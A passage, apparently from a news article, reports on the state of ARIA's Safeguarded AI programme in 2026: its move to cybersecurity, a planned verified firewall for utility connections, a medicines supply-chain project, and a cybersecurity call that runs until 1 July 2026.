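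The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. But the new focus does avoid much of that difficulty, because a program's surroundings are largely other programs, whose rules people have written down. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and water plants.

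By the middle of 2026, the programme had published more plans than verified systems. ARIA highlighted a project on the supply of medicines, whose team had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their supply chains, and was working with companies to develop and test AI tools. A call for cybersecurity projects, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann hopes to extend its methods to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.
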